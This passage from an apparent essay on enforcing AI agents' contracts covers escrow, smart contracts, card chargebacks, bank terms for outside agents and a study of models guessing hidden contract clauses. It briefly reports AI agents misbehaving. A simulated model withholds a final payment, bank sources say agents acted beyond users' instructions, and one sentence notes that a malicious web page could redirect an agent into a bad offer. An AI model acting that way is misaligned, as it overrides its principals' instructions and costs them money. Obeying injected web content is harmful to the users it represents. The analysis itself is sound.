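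Raising only the challenger's bond to 50 would increase this limit to one in three. But an honest buyer would then also need a better than one-in-three chance of winning to make a challenge worthwhile, and a buyer with only 20 to spare couldn't challenge. So the bond has to be high enough to discourage bluffing but low enough for a typical customer to afford.

Delay is a subtler threat. If B needs cash this week, A might challenge the feed just to make B accept 70 today instead of 85 next month. This is another form of hold-up, in which A uses a challenge instead of demanding a new price. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025), a protocol for disputes on the Bitcoin network, limits the time for each round of a dispute and rewards the winner from the loser's bond. Under a similar rule, B would have less reason to give in, because it would receive 100 by waiting. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that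 clients may report false failures to damage a competitor's reputation. A bond makes each false report expensive if the market records a failure only after the client has posted the bond.

Escrow also requires both sides to trust the holder, who may pay the wrong party, go bankrupt or disappear with the money. It removes the need to find or sue anyone only while the holder does its job. Still, it is easier to check one established firm than thousands of unknown agents. An escrow agreement should state that the holder keeps deposits on trust and in a separate account, to avoid the risk that customers in *Quoine* would have faced if the exchange had gone bankrupt. The holder should also carry insurance against its own mistakes. The parties can instead have a program hold the money, but then they risk faulty code rather than a dishonest holder.

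Idle money is a smaller problem for large firms than for new ones. If delivery takes 30 days and the challenge period lasts seven, the price of 85 and a bond of 15 are locked up for 37 days. At an interest rate of 10% a year, this costs about 1, compared with a surplus of 30. But a new seller with only 500 in cash can back ten open orders at a time if each needs a bond of 50, or 33 if each needs 15. An underwriter could post the bonds for a fee, as in construction, or a market could lower them for sellers with a good record. But a new seller has no record and will probably pay the highest fee.

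Escrow and arbitration are too expensive for some small deals. Tomašev and colleagues expect simple, low-risk tasks to go without such safeguards when they would cost more than the task is worth. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* recommends escrow for high-value commitments. For large numbers of cheap transactions, where disputes would cost too much to pursue, it suggests having trusted software check, before or around the time of payment, whether the seller delivered what it promised.

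## The case for contracts that execute themselves

Escrow works only if both sides can trust the holder. A smart contract replaces the holder with a program on a blockchain. The buyer of the $200 logo sends the money to the program, which pays the designer once the agreed condition is met. Supporters conclude that neither side needs to know who the other is, whether it is honest or which country's courts could reach it, because neither side can break the contract.

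Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that whoever performs their side of a contract first has no assurance that the other side will follow, unless some common power can compel them both. Werbach and Cornell (2017), in *Contracts Ex Machina*, contrast this argument with the idea of self-executing contracts. Supporters of smart contracts think a program can replace that common power. Some support them for political reasons, and Raskin (2017), in *The Law and Legality of Smart Contracts*, writes of protecting individual autonomy against "state diktat".

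Nobody can shame an AI agent into keeping its word or put it in prison, so *The Agent Economy* concludes that only a smart contract can enforce an agent's agreements. Smart contracts are also cheap enough to use for payments far too small to cover the cost of a court or arbitrator. An agent may want to buy a single answer from an AI model for a tenth of a cent, but payment processors charge at least 30 cents per payment. Some blockchain networks charge a fraction of a cent and can combine many small payments into one.

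If a program had held the whole price from the start in ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol could not have withheld the final payment. The players on Wyse's board did better once a program moved the promised chips.

### From the vending machine to the blockchain

The cryptographer Nick Szabo developed the idea of contracts that execute themselves in the 1990s and regarded the vending machine as their primitive ancestor. The machine displays a price, takes coins and releases a drink, and neither side needs a signature or a court. Theft is unprofitable as long as breaking into the lockbox costs more than the coins inside are worth.

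In *Smart Contracts*, Szabo (1996) proposed building contracts into many kinds of valuable, digitally controlled property. If the owner of a car bought on credit stopped paying, for example, control of the keys could pass to the bank. Szabo saw that even this simple rule needed exceptions, since the car should not shut down while doing 75 mph on the freeway.

*Smart Contracts* (Bushansky, 2026) builds on Szabo's distinction between reactive security, which penalises a breach afterwards, and proactive security, which makes a breach impossible or too expensive. But Szabo's early designs had no reliable way to hold and transfer money. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2008, provided digital money that no bank controlled, although its programming language allowed only simple conditions. Ethereum, a later blockchain, added a language that let people write almost any program. Its founder, Vitalik Buterin,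 described smart contracts as boxes that hold value and unlock only under certain conditions.

*The Agent Economy* goes furthest, treating the smart contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court system. In its example, one agent hires another to run a computation and deposits the payment in a program. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof, which is data that lets the program confirm that the computation is complete. The program checks the proof and pays. The claim is convincing in this example because the proof settles nearly everything the two sides could dispute, which is true of few deals.

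### How a smart contract performs

Suppose A's agent wants to buy a year's access to B's database for 100. B has created a token, a digital record on a blockchain, that entitles its owner to access. B's agent places the token in a program that states the price and an expiry date. The program holds the token, so B can't sell it to someone else in the meantime.

A's agent reads the code and sends 100. The program checks that the amount is right and that the offer is still open, then transfers the money to B and the token to A. The blockchain processes the two transfers as a single transaction, so if either one fails, neither takes effect.

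Neither side has to perform first, so Bushansky compares the arrangement to barter. But the program guarantees only the exchange of money for the token, so A still depends on B to keep the database running for a year.

A program can also carry out a deal that lasts for months. In Werbach and Cornell's example, Abby insures a farmer, Bob, against heat. Bob pays monthly, and Abby owes a lump sum if the temperature exceeds 100 degrees for more than five days in a row. They write these terms in code, choose a weather website as their oracle, make enough money available to cover what each may owe, and sign. The program deducts Bob's payment each month and checks the temperature each day. After the sixth hot day in a row, it transfers the lump sum to Bob, who doesn't have to file a claim that Abby could refuse.

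This certainty ties up a lot of money. Suppose Abby insures 100 farmers in different regions for $10,000 each, and each has a 5% chance of a payout. She expects to pay $50,000, but to guarantee every contract she must lock up $1 million. An ordinary insurer could keep a much smaller reserve, because a heatwave is unlikely to hit all the farmers in the same year. Werbach and Cornell note that traders in financial derivatives typically avoid funding all their trades in advance for a similar reason. If Abby locks up less, Bob must again trust her to pay.

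### Terms that suit code

A program can carry out a contract term reliably if it controls the assets and can test the condition with data it already has. It becomes less reliable the more the term depends on outside facts or judgement.

| Term | What a program can do |
|---|---|
| Pay $200 on Friday | Hold the money in advance and release it on time |
| Exchange a token for payment | Complete both transfers together or neither |
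| Deliver a copy of a known file | Compare the file's fingerprint with the agreed one |
| Pay the farmer after a heatwave | Act on a temperature report that it cannot verify |
| Design a good logo | Act on somebody else's verdict |
| Use best efforts to obtain a visa | Check fixed steps, such as the filing date, or act on somebody else's verdict |

"Good faith" and "best efforts" are hard to program because they are meant to cover conduct that the parties didn't list. A travel agency could agree to file a visa application within two days, and a program could check the date. But an agency that filed a careless application on time would pass that check without making its best effort.

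The parties can name an oracle to judge the work, but Gerhardt and Thaw (2020) warn in *Bot Contracts* that an oracle the parties expected to supply information, like an appraiser in a house sale, then becomes a binding arbiter. The parties may not realise that they have largely given up the chance to go to court. For a logo, then, the program replaces the escrow holder, but someone still has to arbitrate.

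Even Bushansky, who calls smart contracts a possible "holy grail" of reliable transactions, says they cannot on their own execute deals that involve personal services, physical goods or ordinary money. That excludes the folding bike and the snowboard in Anthropic's office market. A program could have held the buyer's payment for the snowboard, but somebody would have had to report that the snowboard changed hands before the program could release the money.

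### Code as a cure for hold-up

A program that nobody can alter may also prevent hold-up, because a buyer has less power to renegotiate a price that the program will pay anyway. Holden and Malani develop this argument in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* (2019), starting from an old American lawsuit that shows why courts struggle with hold-up.

The Alaska Packers' Association hired fishermen in San Francisco for $50 for the season plus two cents per salmon. Once the company had taken them to Alaska, the fishermen refused to work for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed. The trial court enforced the higher wage, but the appeal court reversed. The legal scholar Debora Threedy later found support for both sides. The fishermen may honestly have believed that the company's nets were inadequate, or they may have just learned that other crews earned twice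 as much. Unless a court can determine which is true, it can't tell whether the higher wage was a fair adjustment or the result of hold-up.

Holden and Malani propose letting the parties commit themselves in advance. In their example, Corning supplies glass to Apple. The contract gives Corning a default deal it can always insist on, and lets Apple make one final offer of different terms. A program fines Apple if it refuses the default deal or makes a second offer. Paying the fine to Corning would distort Corning's own choices, so the program sends the money to randomly generated accounts and publishes the keys, which lets anyone take it.

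The parties in Maskin and Tirole's mechanism could renegotiate a similar penalty before anyone paid it, but a program that pays automatically gives them no opportunity to renegotiate. Holden and Malani also propose a way to protect the fine from courts. If a judge ordered Corning to pay Apple damages of D to make up for a fine of 100, the program would raise Apple's fine to 100 + D.

But the parties can offset the terms of the first contract with a second one. Suppose A has agreed to pay 80 for B's data feed, and B has already spent 60 preparing it. B can't deliver until A gives it access to A's computer system, and A refuses unless B effectively accepts 50. The program will only pay 80, so A demands that B make up the other 30 by selling it a market report for 10 instead of the usual 40. A has then held up B even though both sides perform the first contract exactly as written.

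Holden and Malani raise this objection themselves. They write the price of the second deal as p₂ − (p₁ − p_H), where p₂ is its normal price, p₁ is the price in the first contract, and p_H is the price that hold-up would have produced. In the example, the second deal's price is 40 − (80 − 50) = 10.

Holden and Malani's simplest answer is a program that fines the parties if they trade again, but this would also block honest repeat business. The program could instead fine them only if the second price is lower than the first, but then a supplier whose costs had fallen couldn't pass on the saving. It could also set rules for all later trades. To detect deals made elsewhere, it would need access to the parties' messages and bank accounts. They concede that in-person conversations would be hard to monitor.

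AI agents' messages would be easier to monitor than human conversations because software can record all of them. But the agents' principals could still agree on the discount over the phone or route it through another company, much as Hart suggested that parties might trade through a middleman. Code therefore makes hold-up harder but not impossible, and many firms would probably refuse to give a program that much access.

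The method has other drawbacks. The program can collect a fine only if the party has enough money or can borrow it. The program also penalises mistakes. If Apple sends a draft offer by accident, the program can't let Apple withdraw it, because Apple could then call any offer a mistake. Holden and Malani had both consulted for a blockchain startup, and Malani advised another blockchain company, though they state that neither role bears on the question.

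Parties who don't know enough to design such a mechanism can have the program penalise every change. Holden and Malani recommend this only if hold-up would cost more than inflexibility, as it does in the data-feed example.

### The cost of inflexibility

*Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (Sklaroff, 2017) argues that rigid terms cause bigger problems than they solve. A program's terms must be fully defined from the start, whereas a prose contract can use a general standard, such as "reasonable quality", and rely on trade customs to give it meaning. Anonymous parties lack that shared context. The parties to a prose contract can also change it informally or overlook a breach.

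A vague term saves money because the parties pay to clarify it only if a dispute arises. Suppose it costs $5 to work out a rule for each of 40 unlikely events, while a dispute over a vague term costs $1,000 and arises in one deal out of 20. Detailed rules then cost $200 per deal, and vagueness costs $50 on average. If an AI agent can work out each rule for 50 cents, the detailed rules cost $20 and become the better choice, provided they prevent the disputes. The cost per deal also falls if thousands of buyers use the same program. Sklaroff's argument is therefore weaker for standard purchases by AI agents than for custom projects, where unlikely events are harder to foresee.

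Sklaroff also compares self-executing contracts to electronic data interchange, a technology from the 1970s that lets firms' computers exchange documents such as orders and invoices. Commentators expected it to replace anything resembling a paper contract. It reduced some costs, but people still made and adjusted the agreements. AI agents could change this, since they can negotiate as well as handle the paperwork.

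The loss of discretion matters most when something goes slightly wrong. If the visa in the travel contract arrives a day late, the program refunds the agency's fee. The family can still choose to pay the agency, but the agency then depends on the family's goodwill, which the program was supposed to make unnecessary.

Reputation may not help either. Vatiero (2019), in *Smart contracts and transaction costs*, points out that parties to smart contracts often use pseudonyms, which are hard to connect with past conduct. Szabo acknowledges the rigidity in his own case for code. In a conference speech described in IBTimes UK's *Nick Szabo says smart contracts substitute an army of lawyers and accountants*, he contrasted flexible law with rigid software, but also stressed how expensive lawsuits are, especially across borders.

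### The defences and remedies that code drops

Werbach and Cornell argue that smart contracts cannot replace contract law because the two do different jobs. A smart contract makes sure in advance that the parties perform, while contract law mainly deals with complaints afterwards, usually by awarding compensation. Those complaints will continue because people who use smart contracts can still lie to or threaten each other, or overlook something when they write the code.

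Gerhardt and Thaw list legal defences that have no effect on a program. A court won't enforce a promise to pay for a murder, and it will release from a contract a child, a victim of fraud or somebody who agreed at gunpoint. A smart contract pays in all these cases if its conditions hold. In one example, David places a bitcoin in a program that will pay Deborah once they complete a separate property deal on the same blockchain. Deborah holds a gun to his head until he agrees to the property deal on her terms. The program registers a completed deal and pays her.

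Although an AI agent can't be physically threatened, a malicious web page can redirect it into accepting a terrible offer, and a self-executing contract would still pay.

Supporters might reply that the parties should write better code. Gerhardt and Thaw accept this up to a point, particularly for standard terms. But the law protects people against fraud even if their contract doesn't mention it, and they usually can't waive that protection. No programmer can list every kind of fraud in advance. The parties could add a switch that stops the program when somebody sues, but they would face much the same costs as with a written contract.

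A court could also let the program run and then order the recipient to return the money. Gerhardt and Thaw doubt this would work. Banks have to freeze an account when a court orders it, but cryptocurrency generally moves only with its owner's private key, so an uncooperative party with no other assets can keep it. This is a serious problem if the other side is anonymous, but Gerhardt and Thaw are too pessimistic about known parties. Copytrack recovered its ether through a court, and an established firm usually has other property that a court can seize.

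Losing these defences matters less in cheap deals. Gerhardt and Thaw note that legal remedies help only those who can hire a lawyer, and many people can't. A buyer who would never sue over $200 gives up little by losing the right to plead fraud, and in return the seller can't take the money without handing over the token. Gerhardt and Thaw consider smart contracts ideal when the outcomes are easy to predict, customary terms apply and both sides are comfortable giving up their defences. Many routine purchases of data or computing time by AI agents would fit that description.

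### Ricardian contracts, and whether prose or code prevails

Parties who want automatic payment without giving up legal protection can sign a contract in prose and attach a program to it. *An Introduction to Smart Contracts and Their Potential and Inherent Limitations* (Levi, 2018) distinguishes between code that is the entire agreement and code that complements a written one. A Ricardian contract ties the prose to the code, and ClawBank's two agents used one for their logo deal.

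The parties write an ordinary document and mark the values that a program needs, such as the price, the deadline and the designer's account. They sign the document and compute its fingerprint. The program copies the marked values and stores the fingerprint. Anyone who later examines the payment can use the fingerprint to identify the document and check that its text hasn't changed. The price in the code matches the price in the document because the program copied it from there.

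But the fingerprint can't show that the program does what the prose requires. Suppose the prose obliges the buyer to pay for any logo that meets the brief, but the program pays only if the buyer presses a button within seven days, and otherwise returns the money. The buyer starts using a logo that meets the brief, ignores the button and gets a refund. The buyer still owes $200 under the prose, even though the deal is over under the program's rules.

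The contract can specify whether the prose or the code prevails. If the prose prevails, the program was only a method of payment, and the designer can sue for the $200. If the code prevails, the refund stands, and the designer should have tested the program before signing. If the contract doesn't specify, a court has to work out what the parties intended. When people have signed a document without ever looking at the code, the prose is better evidence of their intent. This reasoning is weaker for two AI agents that can read both.

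The program moves the money first, whether the code or the prose prevails in law. If a clause gives priority to the prose, the designer can sue, but the buyer keeps the $200 until the designer wins. A designer who doesn't know the buyer's name can't sue at all. The code will usually prevail in practice when strangers make small deals.

Testing can catch many mismatches before anyone signs. Holden and Malani note that parties can simulate, with little effort, how a program would behave on a wide range of inputs. The designer's agent could simulate a buyer who never presses the button, see that the program returns the money, and insist on a change.

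Such a test can't reveal a bad rule that appears in both the prose and the code. Ciliberto and colleagues promise that proof-carrying contracts will enforce the agreed limits whatever the agent attempts, and will pay the provider once it proves the work complete, without the client's approval. They concede that enforcing the clauses doesn't help if the agreement is wrong. If the logo contract treated a buyer's silence as rejection in both its prose and its code, the program would match the document, but the designer would go unpaid whenever the buyer didn't reply.

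## The case for platform operators

A logo designer who sells through an online marketplace has an easier remedy against a buyer who takes the files and never releases the payment. The designer can complain to the marketplace. Its staff can see that the buyer downloaded the logo, release the payment themselves and close the account if the buyer keeps doing this.

The argument for platform operators starts with how people already handle small losses. A shopper whose $50 parcel never arrives complains to the marketplace or the card company and rarely thinks of suing. The operator checked both parties' identities when they signed up, has a record of the order and controls the payment, so it can settle the complaint without tracing anyone or seizing property. When an AI agent trades through an account with the operator, the same rules apply to its principal.

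### Rules that both sides have already accepted

An operator's power comes from its terms of service, the contract that every user accepts when opening an account. These terms let two agents with no prior dealings trade under the same rules on refunds and deadlines without negotiating them. The *Agentic Commerce Series* (2026), a set of articles by the American law firm FBT Gibbons, suggests that payment networks may already have written the most important rules for purchases by agents.

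Card payments depend on a chain of such contracts. The shopper has a contract with the bank that issued the card (the issuer), and the merchant has one with its own bank (the acquirer). Both banks have agreed to follow the rules of a network such as Visa or Mastercard. The issuer has no contract with the merchant, but it can recover money from the merchant through this chain.

When an agent places an order, the merchant needs to know whether the agent represents a cardholder. Davis Wright Tremaine describes several schemes for verifying agents. Visa's scheme gives agents credentials that banks can check when approving a payment. Mastercard's ties an agent to a customer's account and instructions. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, helps websites recognise requests from agent providers it has verified. Mastercard already lets approved agents make card transactions, according to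 American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*.

The merchant also needs to know whether the cardholder wanted this purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence of this through digitally signed records called mandates. An Intent Mandate contains the user's instructions, such as a price limit, a preferred merchant or a requirement that the purchase be refundable. A Cart Mandate confirms that the user approved the specific purchase or that the agent made it within the user's limits. Mandates help prove that the agent had authority to make the agreement, while the Legal Context Protocol helps prove its terms.

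Mandates could resolve much of the argument about apparent authority, because a merchant that can read a $200 limit cannot reasonably believe that the agent may spend $480. They help less with a vague instruction like "find me a nice bag". Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues caution in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* that neither courts nor regulators have yet tested this kind of record.

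### One purchase, from complaint to final loss

Suppose a shopper tells an agent to buy a returnable carry-on bag for at most $200. The agent instead buys a $480 bag on final sale and charges it to the shopper's credit card.

The shopper complains to the issuer that nobody authorised the purchase. If a customer reports unauthorised transactions properly, American law typically caps the customer's loss at $50 for credit cards and up to $500 for debit cards, and the card networks' own rules often reduce it to zero. If the issuer accepts the complaint, it refunds the $480.

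The issuer then reclaims the money from the acquirer, which takes it from the merchant. This reversal is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest it with evidence that the cardholder authorised the purchase. Here the Intent Mandate has a limit of $200, so the merchant will probably lose the dispute. Its loss is $480 unless it gets the bag back, and it may try to recover any remaining loss from the company that supplied the agent.

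A different set of facts can put the loss on somebody else.

| What happened | What the signed record shows | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used a stolen card number | No signature from the cardholder | The merchant |
| The agent ignored a $200 limit | A purchase above the limit | The merchant, which could have checked |
| The shopper set a $500 limit and dislikes the bag | A purchase within the limit | The shopper |
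| The bag never arrived | A valid purchase | The merchant |

The law is least settled when an agent ignores its limit. Regulation E contains the main federal rules for debit cards and bank transfers. Klungness and colleagues point out that it defines an unauthorised transfer as one that somebody other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority". The regulation leaves open what happens when an AI agent violates its instructions.

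Banks can argue that customers are responsible for their agents' purchases. Someone who lends a debit card to a friend is generally liable for what the friend spends until they tell the bank to stop accepting the friend's transactions. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, warns that the usual limit on customers' losses may therefore not apply to agents' purchases. But the rule, part of Regulation E, refers to giving the card to another person, and software is not a person. Lande (2026) warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents' purchases could dramatically increase what banks owe under the regulation.

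PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. For example, federal credit card law lets a customer dispute a charge for goods that never arrived. Federal debit card rules have no equivalent, although the card networks' own rules partly fill this gap. A careful principal would therefore give its agent a credit card.

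Chargebacks have an advantage over escrow because nobody has to lock up the price of each order for weeks. The merchant gets its money soon after the sale, and the acquirer can deduct any later refund from the merchant's revenue from new sales. If the merchant has gone out of business, the acquirer bears the loss. Acquirers therefore have a reason to check merchants before accepting them, and may hold back part of a risky merchant's revenue.

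### Why exclusion works

An operator can also punish a cheat by refusing to do business with it again. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast showed in 1990 how this threat can enforce contracts without help from a state. Their paper, *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, concerns medieval merchants who came from distant cities to trade at fairs in Champagne. Two merchants might never meet again, and a judge at the fair had little power over one who had gone home.

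In their model, a merchant can pay the judge a small fee before a deal to find out whether the other side has any unpaid judgments. If the other side then cheats, the merchant can pay another fee to bring a complaint, and the judge awards damages. The judge can't force anyone to pay, but keeps a record of cheats who don't, and later partners who ask the judge will not trust them. A merchant who expects enough future trade will therefore pay the damages. Only merchants who asked beforehand may complain, so merchants keep paying for information even when hardly anyone cheats.

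The same reasoning applies to a marketplace. Suppose a seller earns $5 on each order and expects 40 more, so its place in the market is worth $200. It could gain $60 by taking a payment and sending nothing. If the operator would expel it for that, the seller does better by delivering.

This calculation changes if the seller can come back under another name. Suppose a new account costs $10 to set up, and cautious buyers pay new sellers less, so the seller earns only $2 on each of its first ten orders. Returning then costs $10 plus ten times $3, or $40 in total, and the seller gains $20 by cheating. In general, a seller stays honest if

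g ≤ min(V, R),

where g is the gain from cheating, V is the value of the seller's future trade on the platform and R is the cost of coming back. The operator can raise R by requiring a $30 deposit that a cheat forfeits. Returning then costs $70, and cheating no longer pays. But honest newcomers have to put up the deposit as well.

V also shrinks as a seller prepares to leave. A seller with two orders left has only $10 of future profit to protect, which puts it in much the same position as the customers in ContractSim who skipped their last payment. An operator can hold back a departing seller's final revenue until buyers have had time to complain.

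R is harder to keep high with AI agents because software can take a new name in seconds. The operator should therefore attach an agent's record to its principal. If Mastercard ties an agent to a customer's account, closing the account also shuts out the next agent the customer tries to use with it. Companies are harder to exclude than people because an owner can form a new one. ClawBank already sets up companies and bank accounts for agents, so an operator would have to find out who owns each company before letting it trade.

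### Reputation scores

Many marketplaces also publish ratings, which let buyers avoid a poor seller before the operator has to expel it. A rating is a weaker signal than the medieval judge's record, which listed only people who had lost a case and not paid. Anyone who completes a deal may be able to leave one, so a seller could have its own agents buy from it and praise the service.

Operators can make fake ratings expensive by accepting ratings only for paid orders. If the platform takes 5% of each sale, a fake $10 order costs the seller 50 cents, and 100 good ratings cost $50. That is enough to discourage somebody selling $5 logos, but not somebody planning to disappear with a $5,000 deposit. The operator could also weight ratings by order size, so that many tiny sales earn a seller little trust for a large one.

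A good rating can also go out of date when a seller switches to another model. But the seller's principal still has a reason to protect the rating and can choose the new model with that in mind.

Ratings and exclusion can harm honest sellers too. Suppose a seller earns $20,000 a year on one marketplace, and a buyer threatens to complain unless the seller refunds $60 for good work. If the seller sees a 1% chance that the complaint will get its account closed for a year, its expected loss is $200, so it will pay. An operator can reduce this pressure by hearing appeals and penalising buyers who repeatedly make false complaints, but both take staff time, and the operator may earn only a few dollars on a $60 order.

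### When the operator writes the rules

Milgrom and colleagues also considered a dishonest judge, who might threaten to blacklist honest merchants unless they paid bribes. Even this judge can have a reason to behave well if the merchants would otherwise take their business elsewhere. A modern operator has a similar incentive as long as its users can leave. But it also writes its own rules, and it may have a financial interest in the outcome. Quoine, for example, traded on the exchange it ran and reversed trades that its terms described as irreversible.

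In November 2026, the American bank Citi added a section on AI agents to its online user agreement (Citi, 2026). The section favours the bank as operator and cautions customers against giving outside agents access to their accounts. If a customer does so anyway, Citi treats everything the agent does as authorised, even if it contradicts the customer's instructions. If the login details leak, Citi also treats anything others do with them as authorised. The bank accepts no duty to investigate and may block any outside agent without notice.

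These terms don't apply to agents that Citi provides. A customer whose outside agent sends $900 to the wrong person may therefore be worse off than one whose Citi agent makes the same mistake.

*AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026), a consultant's article based on TechCrunch's reporting, adds that PNC changed its terms in the same week and that Citizens emailed its customers a similar warning. This second-hand account is the only evidence of the PNC change. The Citizens warning fits a broader rule in the bank's *Citizens Digital Terms and Conditions*, which makes customers who share a password responsible for the other party's transfers, even ones that go beyond what the customer authorised.

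Wells Fargo's wording is softer. From November 24, the bank "may" treat requests from an outside AI tool as the customer's own, according to *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026).

A bank can't enforce all of these terms, because the federal law behind Regulation E bars agreements that waive consumers' rights under it. Citi accepts this in part, since it makes customers responsible for agents' errors only as far as the law allows. Its rule on leaked passwords seems the easiest to challenge, because a thief who steals a login from an AI company didn't get it from the customer. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' liability policies are unfair.

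Banks also have a reasonable complaint. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper told it to buy, according to the PYMNTS report on the panel. Sources at several banks say some agents have acted independently of their users' instructions (Bonk, 2026, *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts*). If banks always had to pay for these errors, the companies that build the agents would have less reason to prevent them. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions.

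It seems best for the provider to bear the final loss, because it can fix the agent. Waiting for the provider to pay would work badly, though, because a customer with an empty account needs a quick refund. The bank could refund the customer first and then recover the money from the provider, much as it recovers a chargeback from a merchant. For this to work, providers would have to join the chain of contracts, perhaps as a condition of getting credentials for their agents from Visa or Mastercard.

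The banks' restrictions are harder to accept as purely a matter of safety. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that in October large banks let outside agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own. Albu reports that banks have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest. A bank that blocks such an agent may prevent a theft, but it also keeps cheap deposits that the customer would have been better off moving.

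### Amazon v. Perplexity

An operator can also decide which agents may deal on its platform. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. Amazon complained that the agent entered its store without permission and presented itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that customers should be free to choose who shops for them, and that Amazon wanted people to keep seeing its advertisements.

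FBT Gibbons reports that a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. The judge thought Amazon was likely to show that Perplexity's agent had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts, and that computer access law required both. The injunction is temporary and does not decide the case, and an appeal court can suspend or overturn it.

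The court's reasoning strengthens operators as enforcers, because an operator that can't keep out an unidentified agent can't expel one that cheats either. Amazon also has a fair point that an agent should identify itself. But Amazon offers its own shopping assistants, and the same power would let it exclude a well-behaved agent that compares Amazon's prices with other shops'. FBT Gibbons warns that competition suffers when the gatekeeper picks the agent. A rule that let operators demand identification and expel agents for misconduct, but not for competing with them, would keep most of the enforcement benefit.

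### Deals that no single operator covers

An operator can act only on the accounts it controls. Suppose a buyer's agent finds a designer on one marketplace, agrees the terms by email and pays from a cryptocurrency wallet. The marketplace can remove the designer's listing but can't return the money. The wallet company may never have dealt with the designer. No card issuer is involved, so nobody can start a chargeback. Klungness and colleagues note that Regulation E's protections don't extend to payments made entirely in cryptocurrency.

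Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation governs, shared environments where several organisations accept common rules, and open environments with no central authority. A company's internal purchasing agents are an example of the first, and a card network is a shared environment. A deal that starts on one platform and ends on another may take place in an open environment, even if each platform has good rules of its own.

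The Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quotes a hearing at which the American congressman Bill Foster imagined a future where most transactions happen between agents and the choice of payment system is a side issue. Foster worried about whether the law would be clear enough when such a payment went wrong. Card networks solved a similar problem by getting thousands of banks to accept the same dispute rules. Marketplaces and wallet companies could do the same for agents, but a merchant that mostly gains from payments that can't be reversed has little reason to join.

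A new company could instead stand between the platforms, hold the buyer's money and reverse a payment when something went wrong. In the United States, it might then need a money transmission licence in every state where it operated. Klungness and colleagues explain that this depends largely on how much control a platform has over its users' money. A platform that can pause or redirect payments, even if only to stop fraud, is more likely to need a licence than software that only carries out payments the user has already approved. The new company would need that same power to refund a cheated buyer.

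## Who decides what an unclear term means and whether the work was done

A company that can refund buyers still has to decide whether the seller cheated. Every enforcer needs someone to make that decision, including a smart contract, which relies on an outside verdict for anything its code can't check.

Suppose the designer of the $200 logo has agreed to deliver "final files" by Friday. The designer sends a finished image on Thursday, and the buyer objects that it also needs the editable version. A timestamp shows when the image arrived, but someone has to decide what "final files" means. If the contract doesn't settle the point, a court may supply the missing term. Courts usually describe this as working out what the parties would have agreed. Many legal scholars doubt that courts can do this, because they assume a contract holds little evidence about the points it leaves out. On that view,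 judges must fall back on policy or their own preferences.

### Guessing a hidden clause

Arbel and Hoffman (2026) tested that assumption in *Generative Gap Filling*. They took real signed contracts, hid a clause the parties had negotiated, and invented a dispute that the clause would have settled. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four answers, which the researchers could mark right or wrong by checking them against the hidden clause.

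They began with three contracts. In the first, a talent agency had booked a rapper for a $40,000 show, which the rapper cancelled after a fall. The hidden clause let the agency keep its commission unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. In the second, an injured worker hired a law firm for a share of any payout, then accepted $60,000 from the employer the next day without telling the firm. The hidden clause still gave the firm its full fee. In the third, a tea company told its supplier to expect an order for 110,000 extra bottles and later refused them. The hidden clause let the supplier charge for stock it had made based on a forecast, even without a signed order.

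The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models that each took the test 20 times. Guessing would have scored 25%. The public scored 55%, the lawyers 59% and the models 88%. The difference between the lawyers and the public was not statistically significant. Claude Opus 4.6 got everything right, and GLM 5.1, the weakest model, scored 70%.

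The lawyers did worse than the public on the bottles, mostly because they assumed that the supplier could charge only for signed orders, which is a common arrangement. The models made a similar mistake when asked in a follow-up question what price the supplier could charge. Of the 84 runs that correctly made the tea company pay, none got the price right. Nearly all chose the price printed at the start of the contract, although the hidden clause allowed the supplier to charge current prices or the cost of materials plus storage. Across the three contracts, the models answered both questions correctly 54% of the time, against about 26% for people. An enforcer has to decide how much a party owes as well as whether it owes anything, so 88% overstates how often these models would have reached the right ruling.

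### How much the models took from the text

A model could score well without reading the contract closely, by relying on what such contracts usually provide. Arbel and Hoffman tested for this by redrafting the three contracts to favour the opposite side, and by giving the model only the title and the dispute. They also tested 119 other commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, that companies had filed with the US securities regulator.

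| What the models saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts with a clause hidden | 88% |
| The same contracts redrafted to favour the other side | 60% |
| Only the title and the dispute | 68% |
| 119 recent contracts with a clause hidden | 87% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden clause followed the usual rule | 94% |
| Those of the 119 whose hidden clause reversed the usual rule | 60% |

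The models evidently relied heavily on what is normal. They did as well on the law firm's fee and the bottles without the contract as with it. When the researchers reversed a contract, the models changed their predictions to follow the text, but not far enough. Arbel and Hoffman call them "excessively obstinate" and estimate that about two thirds of their success came from general expectations and one third from the contract's wording.

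The talent agency's contract seems to show most clearly how much the wording matters, because without it the models' accuracy fell almost to chance. But readers could still see another section of the contract, under which a cancellation didn't affect the agency's right to commission, and this nearly gives the answer away. A contract whose drafters never thought about cancellation would have no such section, so a hidden clause is probably easier to recover than a term that never existed.

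Two of the models had finished training in August 2025, and they did as well on the 112 contracts filed after that date as on the whole set, so memorized contracts don't explain the results. The type of contract mattered more. The models recovered 98% of hidden clauses in promissory notes, which follow standard forms, but only 61% of hidden clauses about who covers whose losses, which parties tend to negotiate individually.

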